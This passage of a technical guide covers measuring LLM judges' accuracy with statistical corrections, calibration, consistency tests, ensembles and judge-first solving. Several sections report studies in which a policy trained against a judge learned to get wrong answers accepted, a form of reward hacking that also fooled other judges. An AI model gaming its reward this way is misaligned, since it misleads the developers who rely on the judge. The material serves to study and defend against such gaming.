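This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the coat judge, it gives the correct value, $(0.81 - 0.75)/(0.90 - 0.75) = 40\%$.

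The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other numbers.

Rates that are out of date can ruin the correction. The example below is arithmetic on the rates that Zhou published for Qwen3-4B judging its own answers, not a result from the paper:

| Error rates | Acceptance rate | Corrected accuracy | True accuracy |
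|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (FPR 0.651, TPR 0.964) | 0.716, before training | 21% | 21% |
| Before training (FPR 0.651, TPR 0.964) | 0.938, after training | 92% | 20% |
| After training (FPR 0.906, TPR 0.965) | 0.938, after training | 54% | 20% |

The correction works before training, but the judge then began to accept more wrong answers. Applying the same error rates to the later acceptance rate gives $0.287/0.313 = 92\%$, which is too high because the formula attributes the whole rise in acceptance to better answers.

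Freshly measured error rates don't fully solve the problem, because $J$ has fallen to 0.059. An error of 0.02 in the acceptance rate now moves the estimate by $0.02/0.059 = 0.34$. The last row contains an error of this size because its acceptance rate of 0.938 is an average over three training runs, while its error rates come from one of them. That run's acceptance rate must have been about 0.918, which would give the correct estimate of 20%.

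### When the correction is worth using

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. With $N$ judged answers, and labels on $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, it is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

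More verdicts shrink only the first term. For Zhou's judge after training, the margin of error would still be about 29 points with 1,000 fresh labels and unlimited verdicts. Counting the correct answers among the same 1,000 labeled answers, without the judge, would give a margin of 2.5 points.

A judge therefore has to be fairly accurate before its verdicts add anything by this method. Lee and colleagues' condition implies that a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the policy's accuracy is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval.

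Developers can narrow the interval by choosing how to divide the labels between correct and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then adding labels for whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty. With a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 30% and an acceptance rate of 30%, their rule gives about four labelled wrong answers for every correct one. Developers can follow the rule only if they can find more answers of the kind needed, for example in an existing labelled collection.

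An existing collection of labeled answers may have a different share of correct answers than the policy's output. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same on both. Lee and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable when the judge and its prompt don't change. But a policy trained against the judge can raise the false-positive rate by changing which wrong answers it gives, even if the judge is frozen.

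### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, subtracts the judge-truth gap without estimating the two rates. Let $\hat z$ be the judge's verdict on an answer and $z$ its true label, each 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With $N$ answers that have only verdicts and $n$ that also have labels, the estimate is

$$\hat a_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - \hat z_j)$$

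The first term is the acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers, and the second corrects it by the average mistake on the labelled ones. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the same distribution, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat z)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat z - z)}{n}$$

With enough verdicts the first term vanishes, and the precision depends on how much the judge's mistakes vary. For a bad judge this can be worse than using the labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a constant $\lambda$:

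$$\hat a_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat z_j\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. With unlimited verdicts, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of $z$ and $\hat z$ divided by the variance of $\hat z$.

The formulas give these standard errors for a policy with 40% accuracy, using 100 labels and unlimited verdicts:

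| Method | Coat judge (TPR 90%, FPR 75%) | Better judge (TPR 95%, FPR 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 26 points | 2.4 points |
| PPI | 5.7 points | 2.2 points |
| PPI++ | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |

The better judge more than halves the error under every method. The coat judge is nearly useless, and including it reduces precision under every method except PPI++. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled answers are a random subset, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ reaches the lowest variance possible.

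PPI is also inaccurate with old labels. In Zhou's experiment, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by 0.507 before training. Subtracting that gap from the later acceptance rate of 0.938 gives an estimated accuracy of 43%, which is closer than Rogan-Gladen's 92% but still more than twice the true value. PPI also becomes biased when only the share of correct answers changes, a case that Rogan-Gladen handles. PPI++ is therefore better for a fresh random sample of labels. Rogan-Gladen is better for older labels if there is good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed, but there usually isn't during policy training.

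### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method using a random labelled sample can have a lower variance than PPI++. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of true labels PPI++ saves is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between verdicts and true labels. That share is 80% for the better judge in the table and under 4% for the coat judge. For Zhou's judge, it works out at about 8% before training and less than 1% after.

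They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, close to the limit. If they are all acceptances of wrong answers, the judge accepts everything and saves no labels. High agreement with the true labels is therefore little evidence by itself that a judge is useful.

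High agreement with the true labels doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can overrate one model by $1-r$ and underrate another by the same amount. At 95% agreement, it could reverse the order of two models whose accuracies differ by almost 10 percentage points.

Actual savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues estimated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

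A more accurate judge can save more true labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three quarters. The theorem is therefore most restrictive when the policy has become as accurate as its judge, or when a model judges itself and is no more accurate at judging than at answering. It assumes that the developer labels answers at random, so it doesn't rule out further savings from choosing which answers to label.

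### Reporting an interval that can be trusted

Evaluations that use judges often report the acceptance rate with no correction or interval. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Ordinary 95% intervals around the acceptance rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. Intervals that also allowed for uncertainty in the judge's rates contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

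The intervals for the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena had similar coverage but were 18 to 27 points wide. An interval with correct coverage can still be too wide to show whether one round of training helped.

Comparing two models is harder still, because the judge may be better at grading one than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

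| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the rates gave a far worse result than no correction, with a confident answer that had the wrong sign. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. A developer runs the same risk when comparing an early checkpoint of a policy with a later one using one set of rates for both.

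Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and checking the difference. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that the correction is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, with an interval that excluded zero.

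Under Fiedler's checklist for published results, evaluators should name any correction they use, say where its labels came from and whether the models share them, and explain which sources of randomness the intervals cover. They should also report both of the judge's rates and $J$, as well as the difference in $J$ for comparisons, all with intervals. If these look bad, they should weaken the claim rather than pick the method with the most favourable estimate.

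A single pair of rates can also hide variation between kinds of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. In an audit, the developer could treat highly rewarded answers as one such group.

### Measuring scores that are probabilities

Many scorers return, instead of a verdict, a probability that an answer is correct. A scorer is well calibrated if answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Its average score then equals the policy's accuracy, at least on the distribution used to check calibration.

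Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The developer sorts the answers into bins by score, usually ten of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar s_b - \bar z_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar s_b$ their average score and $\bar z_b$ the share that are correct. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each score and its true label:

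$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but the two can rank scorers differently. Suppose 40% of answers are correct. A scorer that gives 0.4 to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Another scorer gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.1 to every wrong one. It is underconfident, so its ECE is 0.1, but it is far more useful as a reward. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.01, which correctly ranks the second scorer as better.

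### Calibration while the policy changes

Researchers usually measure a judge's calibration on a fixed dataset. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured it on the policy's own answers throughout training. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. Here the question is whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. They ask it with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities into $s$, and compute the reward as

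$$r = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \delta\right)$$

This adjustment, called Platt scaling, has only two parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted them to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on maths problems and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key, but didn't use the results in the reward. For comparison, they ran the same training with a judge that was built on the same underlying model and took its probabilities from that model's ordinary next-token predictions.

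| | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus accuracy during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH-500 after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy started at 72.2% on MATH-500. Training on the calibrated reward did about as well as training on the answer key, which raised accuracy to 76.9%. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%. The calibrated reward's average never rose above the policy's accuracy, and there was no sign of reward hacking. But better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy, since the 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the noise. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could help in only a minority of updates.

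The calibration didn't hold when the problems got harder. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy on only the 1,758 problems that the original model solved in at most three of eight attempts. In that run, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

Calibration, like PPI, depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers, so a change in that mix could explain much of this. In the data used for calibration, 36% of answers were correct. If the judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers are distributed as before, but only 17% of answers are now correct, a score of 0.5 should mean about a 27% chance that the answer is correct. By the same reasoning, scores should be too low where the policy is right more often, and the reward was slightly too low on the full set of problems.

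Refitting the two parameters on 100 fresh labels reduced the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 on answers to programming problems. The researchers propose the same for hard maths problems but haven't tested it there. Refitting can't give the judge knowledge it lacks, and scores that are accurate on average can still be inaccurate at the high end. Before refitting, answers to programming problems that scored above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time.

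The study is encouraging but narrow. It used one training run per reward, only maths problems, and a judge about 15 times larger than the policy. A run of 100 steps is also short, since some other policies took longer than that to begin exploiting their rewards. The study's authors work for the company that built the judge.

### When the true labels are doubtful

All these methods treat the labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that human labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. That assumption may be unrealistic for an essay or a research report, and even a few wrong labels can distort a false-positive rate.

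Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time, and the judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The labeller marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are actually wrong, and the judge accepts 5 of them. Another 19 are correct but labelled wrong, and the judge accepts about 18 of those. The measured false-positive rate is $23/69$, or about 33%, more than three times the true rate of 10%.

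Labels that share the judge's mistakes make it look more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Using only the expert scores would avoid this, but a rate estimated from 15 cases can have a margin of error of 25 percentage points.

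One remedy is to treat the cheaper labels as another imperfect judge. Dorner and colleagues note that their analysis also covers crowdworkers used in place of experts. A developer could collect crowdworkers' labels on 2,000 answers, have experts label a random 300 of those, and use PPI++ to correct the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' labels. The same limit on savings applies, so crowdworkers who are no more accurate than the policy would replace at most half of the expert labels.

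It also helps to have two people label the same answers independently and to publish where they disagree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports 92% agreement between labellers on 200 pairs of answers designed to be equally good, along with two coefficients that allow for chance agreement, 0.84 and 0.92. But both labellers chose "equivalent" for 183 of the 184 pairs they agreed on, so they agreed on only one of the 17 pairs where at least one of them chose something else. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether people can reliably detect a difference when there is one.

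Experts can settle disputed cases, but rechecking only those cases can bias the measurement. When experts recheck only the answers on which the judge and the label disagree, every correction moves the labels toward the judge and raises its measured accuracy. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements, and weighting the results appropriately, removes this bias.

If some of the labels are still in doubt, the developer can report a range for the judge's accuracy. When at most 5% of the labels are wrong, the judge's true accuracy is within 5 percentage points of its measured agreement with them. This limit doesn't apply to the false-positive rate, because mislabelled answers may make up a large share of the few answers labelled wrong.

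## Checking a judge without true labels

A developer without true labels can still look for contradictions in a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge compares two solutions to the coat problem and picks whichever comes first. If the developer swaps their order, the judge reverses its verdict, so at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whatever the correct answer is.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for models whose answers people can't grade. The tester chooses a relation $P$ between inputs that guarantees a relation $Q$ between the true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

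$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The tester then searches for inputs that satisfy $P$ but whose outputs break $Q$. In each such case, at least one output is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. But the program's evaluations before and after rotation differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.09% of 200,000 positions. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

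### Testing a judge against itself

Five tests of this kind apply to AI judges. Each one misses any error that the judge makes consistently:

| Test | Example of a contradiction | Faulty judge that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Prefers whichever solution comes first | Prefers 96 dollars in both orders |
| Paraphrase | Finds 96 "correct" but not "accurate" | Accepts 96 under every wording |
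| Transitivity | Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | Always prefers the longer answer |
| Negation | Accepts both "it cost 96" and "it did not cost 96" | Accepts 96 and rejects its negation |
| Whole verdict against separate rules | Finds one rule broken but the ruleset intact | Overlooks the broken rule both times |

Judges fail the swapped-order test surprisingly often. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to reinforcement learning, where a judge compares answers from a single policy. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted:

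| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The figures for people include disagreement between individuals, because different people judged the two orders.

Feng and colleagues also counted the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If the answers have a true ranking, the judge made at least that many mistakes. On the hard version, the count for Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 of the 30 verdicts per question, so its error rate was at least 14%. Most of these changes were needed because the judge gave conflicting verdicts on the same pair when the order of the answers was swapped. This happened on 25% of the 15 pairs, which requires an average of at least 3.75 changes per question and leaves about 0.3 for contradictions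 involving three or more answers.

Some of these conflicts could be random. If a judge picks one answer with probability $p$ regardless of order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found conflicts on 55.4% of pairs across four families of open models, and on 78.8% for Gemma 2, so the order must have affected the verdicts. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but it turns every conflicting pair into a tie, which doesn't show which answer is better.

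Transitivity failures are rarer but affect many documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, against 25% for random verdicts. But across the four qualities tested, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, and a document counts if any one of them is a cycle. In the worst case, 17 of one document's 56 triples were cycles.

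A scalar reward model always passes both of these tests, even if its scores have nothing to do with quality. It scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and the scores always form a ranking.

A fair paraphrase test has to separate the effect of new wording from the judge's ordinary randomness. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two wordings of the instructions and running each wording twice. They subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. A judge that often disagrees with itself on the same prompt can look stable on this measure, because its agreement is already too low for rewording to reduce it much, so the researchers don't interpret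 results for such judges.

Consistency tests can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, included a paraphrase that reversed the meaning of the question, so correct judges appeared inconsistent. It also put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked perfect.

It can be unclear whether a contradiction comes from the judge or from the rules it applies. Liao and colleagues found that their six judges were more lenient when they saw a whole ruleset than when they saw one rule at a time. The change in verdicts was statistically significant for 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the judge. All six were less likely to report a violation of a rule against pursuing unauthorised objectives when they saw that rule alongside the others. Making the judges give a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict helped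 three of them and made two worse.

But rewriting the rules also made the same judge more consistent. With two revised rulesets that stated priorities and exceptions explicitly, 18% and 21% of test scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, and only 4% went the other way. Some of the original contradictions may have come from unclear rules. A contradiction proves that the judge made an error only if breaking any one rule breaks the ruleset.

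### What passing a test proves

Computer science has an exact example of how much a consistency test can prove. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a test of whether a program computes a linear function. The program takes a string of $n$ bits and returns one bit. Its function $f$ is linear if, for all strings $x$ and $y$,

$$f(x \oplus y) = f(x) \oplus f(y)$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying, so $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Every linear function adds up some fixed subset of the bits in this way. There are $2^n$ subsets, so there are $2^n$ linear functions.

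The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random, runs the program on $x$, $y$ and $x \oplus y$, and checks the equation. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, each check fails with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After 300 checks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the program agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs, regardless of the length of the strings.

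However, the test can't show which linear function the program computes. Suppose the correct function is $x_1 \oplus x_2$ but the program returns $x_1$. It passes every check, yet it is wrong whenever $x_2 = 1$, which is half of the inputs. Any wrong linear function also passes every check and is right on exactly half of the inputs, which is no better than guessing at random. The wrong function and the correct one XOR different subsets of the bits, so at least one bit is in only one of the two subsets. Flipping that bit changes the output of one function but not the other, which turns agreement into disagreement or disagreement into agreement. The two functions therefore agree on exactly half of the inputs.

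A few true labels solve the problem. A wrong linear function has a one-half chance of matching the true label of a random input, so it matches the true labels of ten independent random inputs with probability $1/1{,}024$. If the strings have 10 bits, the true labels of the ten strings that contain a single 1 determine the correct function on all 1,024 inputs.

Judges are harder to check for two reasons. First, they have no comparable theorem. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether consistency on subsets of a fixed size is enough for consistency overall. Second, a faulty judge can be right much more than half the time. One that is 90% accurate has a 35% chance of matching the true labels on all of ten randomly chosen cases.

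Consistency scores can still help a developer choose between judges. Across the 13 judges that Feng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between order conflicts and errors on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. But training a judge to be consistent can weaken this relationship.

Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 forecast events, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Instructing it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but the share of forecasts that changed by more than 0.2 when the question was paraphrased rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

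### Asking other judges

A second judge can reveal errors that the first one makes consistently. When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of answers, at least one judge has an error rate of 10% or more. This minimum doesn't count cases where both judges are wrong about the same answer, because they agree in those cases.

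The second judge should come from a different model family than the policy. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did, even though no judge assessed its own answers. One reason may be that judges rate familiar text more highly. Adjusting for the probability each judge assigned to the answers reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although the researchers don't claim that this shows the cause.

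Even judges from other families may share the first judge's errors. Zhou tested this on wrong answers to GSM8K problems, before and after the self-play run in which a Qwen3-4B policy learned to convince itself. The ensemble accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
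| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three-judge ensemble | 44% | 55% |

Qwen3-4B was the only judge used in training, but the other judges all became more likely to accept the policy's wrong answers too. After self-play, the ensemble was barely stricter than Llama alone. These figures come from the run with the least inflation, and the ensemble's average over three runs was 65%.

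If the three judges made independent mistakes, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, which is the product of their separate rates. Zhou argues that the real figure was higher because judges respond to a shared signal, which is how plausible the answer looks. If $s$ is the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ is the probability that judge $i$ accepts it, then

$$\Pr(\text{all three accept}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

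provided that every $q_i$ rises or stays level as $s$ rises, and that the judges' remaining mistakes are independent.

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. Independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three all accept one 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that rate rises to 73%. With a majority vote, the false-positive rate would rise from 50% to 97%. Zhou proves that any rule has this weakness if an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection.

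This argument depends on all the judges following the same signal. Their acceptances of wrong answers correlate at 0.29 to 0.38, which is consistent with that but doesn't show that plausibility is the cause. A judge that ran a calculation could reject a plausible but wrong answer, so adding it to the ensemble would help.

Ensembles can also be more useful on other tasks. When three judges assessed wrong programs from a policy that hadn't been trained against them, the strictest judge accepted 26% and the ensemble accepted only 16%. The ensemble's rate was still 2.4 times what it would have been if the judges had made mistakes independently.

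Using the ensemble as the training reward didn't prevent reward hacking. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can avoid relying on how plausible an answer looks by solving the problem itself. It writes down its own answer $S$ before using the candidate answer $A$, and accepts only if the two match exactly. If $A$ is wrong, it can match $S$ only if $S$ is wrong too. Let $c$ be the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems without seeing the candidates, counting only problems on which the candidate is wrong. If the candidate doesn't influence $S$, then

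$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; \Pr(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - c$$

Under what Zhou calls the independence bound, a judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The real rate is usually lower because the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy.

The bound also gives a test for whether the judge relies on the candidate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. When a prompt told it to recompute the answer but also showed it the candidate, the rate was 0.719. Zhou concludes that the candidate influenced the judge's own solution. This assumes that the judge solved the problem and accepted only exact matches, which the prompt didn't enforce. The judge may instead have skipped the calculation. In either case, it wasn't checking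 the candidate against an independent solution.

When the judge had to write "My answer" and commit to a result before comparing, its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, even though it could still see the candidate. The test used 128 problems, so 0.012 means about one accepted wrong answer. The same change reduced Llama 3.1 8B's false-positive rate to 0.035. Qwen3-4B did equally well on the full set of 1,319 problems when it solved them without seeing the candidate, accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

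Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to its own answer first, but extra reasoning may also have contributed. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problem first had reasoning switched on and 2,048 tokens. A comparison with equal reasoning budgets would separate the two effects.

The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play run, but had the judge write its own solution without seeing the policy's answers, then rewarded the answers that matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation but left the policy's accuracy at maths about the same. With the Gemma policy, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%.

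This reward is still a pseudo-label, because the judge produces the reference answers. If the judge's mistakes resemble the policy's, the method is much less useful. Suppose a copy of the policy judges the coat problem, and it gives the wrong answer, 96 dollars, 60% of the time and the correct answer, 100 dollars, the other 40%. It will accept 60% of the wrong answers and only 40% of the correct ones. The independence bound still holds, but it is too high to be useful.

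The judge must also be able to solve the task. Zhou tried the method on programming problems, using judges to choose among 16 programs. When Qwen3-8B committed to its own solution before judging, the judge-truth gap for the chosen programs fell from 38 to 23 points. The gap rose from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The independence bound applies only to tasks where a program can compare final answers, such as maths problems with a numerical result. It doesn't cover coding, essays or research reports, where two good answers can look very different. For these tasks, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this for future work. Feng and colleagues tried a related method, in which the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers. Order conflicts fell by 16%, which shows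 that the judge was more consistent but not that its rubrics were good.

### Looking at internal activations

A probe of a judge's activations might detect errors that don't show up in its verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains linear probes on four judges to predict whether swapping the order of two answers would change the verdict. The probes use activations from only one order, and on new pairs they predicted changes better than a baseline that didn't use activations. This could avoid running each comparison twice. But the probes don't predict whether a verdict is correct, so, like the swapped-order test, they miss cases where the judge picks the same wrong answer in both orders.

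There is less evidence for scalar reward models. The caution penalty that Yu and colleagues subtract from rewards uses a reward model's internal state, but it detects unfamiliar answers, which are not necessarily wrong. UK AISI's list of research problems includes developing probes that reveal when a reward model's judgments disagree with held-out evaluations. Without true labels, such a probe could learn to detect something other than truth, as happened with Contrast-Consistent Search.
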